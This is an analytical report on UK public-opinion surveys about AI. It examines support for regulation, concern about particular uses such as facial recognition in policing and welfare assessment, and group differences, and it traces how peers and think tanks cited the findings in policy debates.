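Which? also tested them by showing each person three clips, drawn at random from two real and two fake ones, and asking which were fake. The headline result was that 70% failed to get all three right, but someone guessing at random would fail 87.5% of the time. Overall, people judged about 64% of the clips correctly (30% got three right, 41% two, 21% one and 8% none). With only four clips in the test, one very good or very bad fake could have changed that figure a lot.

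## Support for regulation and the use of the findings in policy

In the second Ada–Turing wave, in autumn 2024, 72% of people said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. Other polls also suggest that most people in the UK want AI regulated. The ten-point rise is less certain, because the two waves differed in several ways. Researchers, a think tank and a member of the House of Lords have quoted the survey in policy arguments, but the documents that quote it don't show that it changed a decision.

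### Why the survey asks about particular uses

The first wave covered 17 uses of AI, from unlocking a phone with facial recognition to autonomous weapons. Fieldwork began two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the answers mostly reflect opinion from before chatbots became big news. The second wave kept six of these uses and added LLMs and mental health chatbots.

The researchers avoided asking only about "AI" because many people find the term hard to pin down. In a 2022 survey cited by the Ada Lovelace Institute, just 13% said they could fully explain it. Opinion also depends heavily on the use, as these results from the second wave show:

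| Use of AI | See it as beneficial | Concerned about it |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 91% | 39% |
| General-purpose LLMs | 63% | 47% |
| Robotic care assistants | 55% | 58% |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare | 47% | 59% |
| Driverless cars | 45% | 75% |
| Mental health chatbots | 36% | 63% |

Only 18% of people had heard of AI that assesses welfare claims, so most of the 59% who were concerned about it had just learned of it from the survey.

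Concern about the use of AI in welfare assessment rose from 44% in the first wave, the sharpest increase of any use. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that concern rose for all six uses that the survey asked about again. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* counts five, leaving out driverless cars, where concern rose by only three points.

### The question behind the 72%

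The researchers asked what, if anything, would make people more comfortable with AI, and let them tick as many measures as they liked.

| Measure | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations | 62% | 72% |
| Procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision | 59% | 65% |
| Information on how AI made a decision about you | Not offered | 61% |

The first option referred to laws that "prohibit certain uses of technologies and guide the use of all AI technologies". Someone who ticked it might have wanted a ban on facial recognition or only basic rules for companies.

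The 72% could also be too low as a measure of support, because people can support a law without it making them comfortable with AI. Those already relaxed about AI may favour a new law without needing it to feel comfortable, and those who will never be comfortable with AI may want very strict laws but still leave the box empty. However, the box was easy to tick, since the question mentioned no drawbacks of regulation and people had just gone through lists of things that could go wrong.

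Summaries of the survey often present comfort as support. The Ada Lovelace Institute did so in the headline of its press release on the first wave, *Majority of British public support ‘laws and regulations’*, and NatCen did the same with the 72%. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025) went further and referred to "stricter" laws, although the question didn't ask people to compare new laws with existing ones.

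The rise from 62% to 72% is too big to be due to chance, which would rarely produce a gap of more than about two points between random samples of this size. The addition of Northern Ireland cannot explain it either, because only 156 respondents lived there. Even if all of them had ticked the box, the figure for everyone else would still be about 71%.

The change of panel is harder to rule out, since Kantar ran the first wave and NatCen the second, and they recruited different people in different ways. The choice of uses may also have made laws seem more necessary in the second wave, because both waves asked about particular uses before regulation. Everyone in the first wave had just been asked about unlocking a phone, and many about robot vacuum cleaners or smart speakers. The second wave dropped these and asked everyone about policing, welfare, mental health chatbots and driverless cars.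 However, the first wave also included alarming items, such as autonomous weapons.

The Ada Lovelace Institute treats comparisons between the waves as a sign of a trend rather than proof of one. Some of the rise is probably real, since concern about AI also rose. But the evidence of growing concern comes from the same two samples, so it can't confirm that the rise is real.

The figures on an independent regulator are even harder to compare. Asked who should be most responsible for making sure AI is used safely, 41% chose an independent regulator in the first wave and 58% in the second. The second wave almost certainly let people choose more answers, which could explain the whole increase. People in the first wave could choose at most two, so the shares could not add up to more than 200%. In the second wave, four answers add up to about 183%: an independent regulator, AI companies (also 58%),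 international standards bodies and an oversight committee with citizen members. Under the old limit, government, scientists and the organisations that use AI would have only 17 points between them, yet each of the seven main answers had at least 16% in the first wave.

The second wave also covered specific powers, and 88% of respondents thought it important that the government or regulators, not just private companies, could stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm. This is closer to a direct question about regulation, but few people would say that a seriously harmful product should stay on sale.

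People were more divided about decisions made by AI. In the second wave, 63% were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives. Only 8% thought accuracy mattered more than an explanation, while 37% wanted humans to make the decisions and explain them.

### Ethnicity, income and politics

In the second wave, the researchers only partly succeeded in including more people from groups that surveys often miss. They wanted at least 380 Black respondents, but NatCen's panel had only 353 Black members. They invited all 353, and 198 took part.

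Facial recognition in policing concerned 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people, compared with 39% of the public overall. The margin of error for the Black respondents is about seven points, so the 18-point gap between them and the public is very unlikely to be due to chance. More than 60% of both Black and Asian people worried that the technology would lead to false accusations.

Black and Asian people were more positive than the public about LLMs, however, with 80% of each group seeing them as beneficial, compared with 63% of the public. The Ada Lovelace Institute's press release, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), is therefore too sweeping when it describes underrepresented groups as more concerned about AI and less likely to see its benefits.

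For nearly all the uses, people on low incomes were less likely to see a benefit. The researchers calculated a net score by subtracting each person's concern rating from their benefit rating. People on low incomes had lower net scores for most uses, even after the researchers adjusted for age, education, ethnicity and digital skills. Differences between Black respondents and others were no longer statistically significant after a similar adjustment.

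In their chapter on the same data, Sippy and colleagues write that people on low incomes were more concerned about every use. LLMs are an exception, concerning 42% of people on low incomes and 47% of the public.

The chapter is mainly about politics. It compares the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third, and the most libertarian third with the most authoritarian third.

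| Would make people more comfortable | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations | 76% | 70% | 77% | 67% |
| Approval by a government regulator | 58% | 55% | 58% | 54% |

The libertarians who were keener on laws don't necessarily want a small state. British Social Attitudes uses the word for people with liberal views on matters such as crime and tradition.

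Support for regulation differed slightly between the left and the right, although the chapter's summary describes it as "equally high" on both. Three of the four gaps in the table remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for income, education and other characteristics. A majority in every group supported regulation. Income and digital skills were more closely related to views on regulation than politics was.

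Political views mattered more for some specific uses of AI. On a scale from −3 (all concern) to +3 (all benefit), AI that assesses welfare claims scored −0.6 among people on the left and +0.2 among people on the right. Facial recognition in policing scored +0.7 among libertarians and +1.6 among authoritarians. A government could therefore find broad support for rules on AI and still face political disagreement over how the police may use it.

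### Polls that ask about regulation directly

In March 2023, three months after the first wave ended, the polling company Public First asked 2,000 UK adults about a new government agency to regulate AI models. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, 62% supported it. The first wave's figure on laws and comfort happens to be the same, but that question did not ask about support.

*What the UK public thinks about AI*, a report on a newer survey by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, found a much larger majority, with 85% of people wanting stronger laws to make AI safe and secure and 10% preferring voluntary guidelines for the industry. YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults in December 2025. People sign up to YouGov's panel, so the poll has the same weakness as the surveys on Prolific. The reported options also leave little room for people who think existing laws are enough.

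The report presents the 85% as continuing a rise from 62% to 72% in the Ada–Turing survey. It also cites 89% from a late-2025 Ada Lovelace Institute poll in which people put safety ahead of speed. Only the 62% and 72% come from the same question. The 85% and 89% strengthen the case that a majority wants regulation, but they can't show how fast that majority is growing.

ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports that two-thirds of respondents in a King's College London poll said AI companies should be closely regulated, even if this slows development. The article gives neither the sample size nor the full question, but the result is useful because it mentions a drawback of regulation. Depending on the wording, between about 60% and 90% of people favour regulation.

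Although many people want laws on AI, about 80% of people in the YouGov data had little or no trust in the government's ability to control it. People also disagreed more on specific questions. They were almost evenly divided on whether the NHS should share patient data with technology companies to improve services.

Ethnic minority respondents were a little less likely than White British ones to support strong regulation (79% compared with 86%). They were also almost twice as likely to trust the government on AI, so lower trust in the state can't explain the gap.

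### What policymakers have done with the survey

The first Ada–Turing report recommended that policymakers consider setting up an independent AI regulator and make sure that people can seek redress when AI makes a mistake. When the second report came out in March 2025, Octavia Field Reid used the Ada Lovelace Institute's press release to criticise the government for failing to legislate and to warn of a public backlash. Margetts, speaking for the Turing, instead pointed to the government's existing promise to fund regulators to build up their AI expertise.

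The survey's findings are consistent with both positions. A respondent who ticked "laws and regulations" might be satisfied with better-funded regulators enforcing existing laws, or might want a new act of Parliament.

In a September 2025 paper, the Tony Blair Institute used the survey to support a third position. It cites both waves as evidence that people expect the government to manage the risks of AI, but calls the UK's approach, in which each regulator deals with AI in its own sector, "sound" and recommends filling gaps in the law. The paper's overall aim is to build trust so that more people use AI.

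This citation is weaker evidence of outside influence than it seems, because one of the survey's researchers helped write the paper that cites it. *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*, an Oxford Internet Institute article by Margetts and Mökander (2025), lists Margetts among the paper's eight authors. She had also worked on both Ada–Turing waves.

Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Debate* (2025) records that the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond asked in Parliament on 17 November 2025 when the government would introduce an AI bill. He quoted the survey's 72% figure, correctly describing it as a finding about comfort, and called for a bill covering the whole economy "right now".

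Lord Holmes asked for a bill first and then cited the survey's 72% figure in support. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025), the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that the UK already regulates AI based on the context in which people use it. She didn't dispute the figure or promise a bill.

He tried again in a debate in June 2026, this time quoting the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes", as Westminster Brief reports. Several peers agreed that the UK needed a law. Others opposed a single AI regulator, and one argued that more red tape would favour big companies that can afford compliance departments. Another peer noted that the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, had not mentioned an AI regulation bill.

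In July 2026, a minister answered another question about AI legislation by pointing to a planned "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's transcript. The stated aim was a regulatory system that helps the economy benefit from AI, which is quite different from the general AI law that Lord Holmes had used the survey to support. The survey may still have influenced officials in less visible ways, but showing that would require a document recording a choice they made differently because of it.

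The Alan Turing Institute lists the first wave of the Ada–Turing survey and the deepfake survey on its public policy programme's impact page. Both entries describe the findings but no resulting action. The page has stronger evidence of impact for another Turing project, a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, which the Council of Europe adopted.

The page doesn't list Williams's election experiments, but an institute's own list of highlights is not a full record of who has used its research.

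The experiments are relevant to government policy. In the November 2025 session, a peer asked whether ministers took AI disinformation as seriously as cyberattacks. Baroness Lloyd answered by welcoming a recommendation that schools teach children to spot fake news, including AI-generated content. Nobody in the exchange mentioned the experiments, in which adults often failed to recognise AI-written text even though they were looking for it. Teaching children to check where a story comes from would avoid that problem, whereas teaching them to recognise an AI's writing style probably wouldn't help much.
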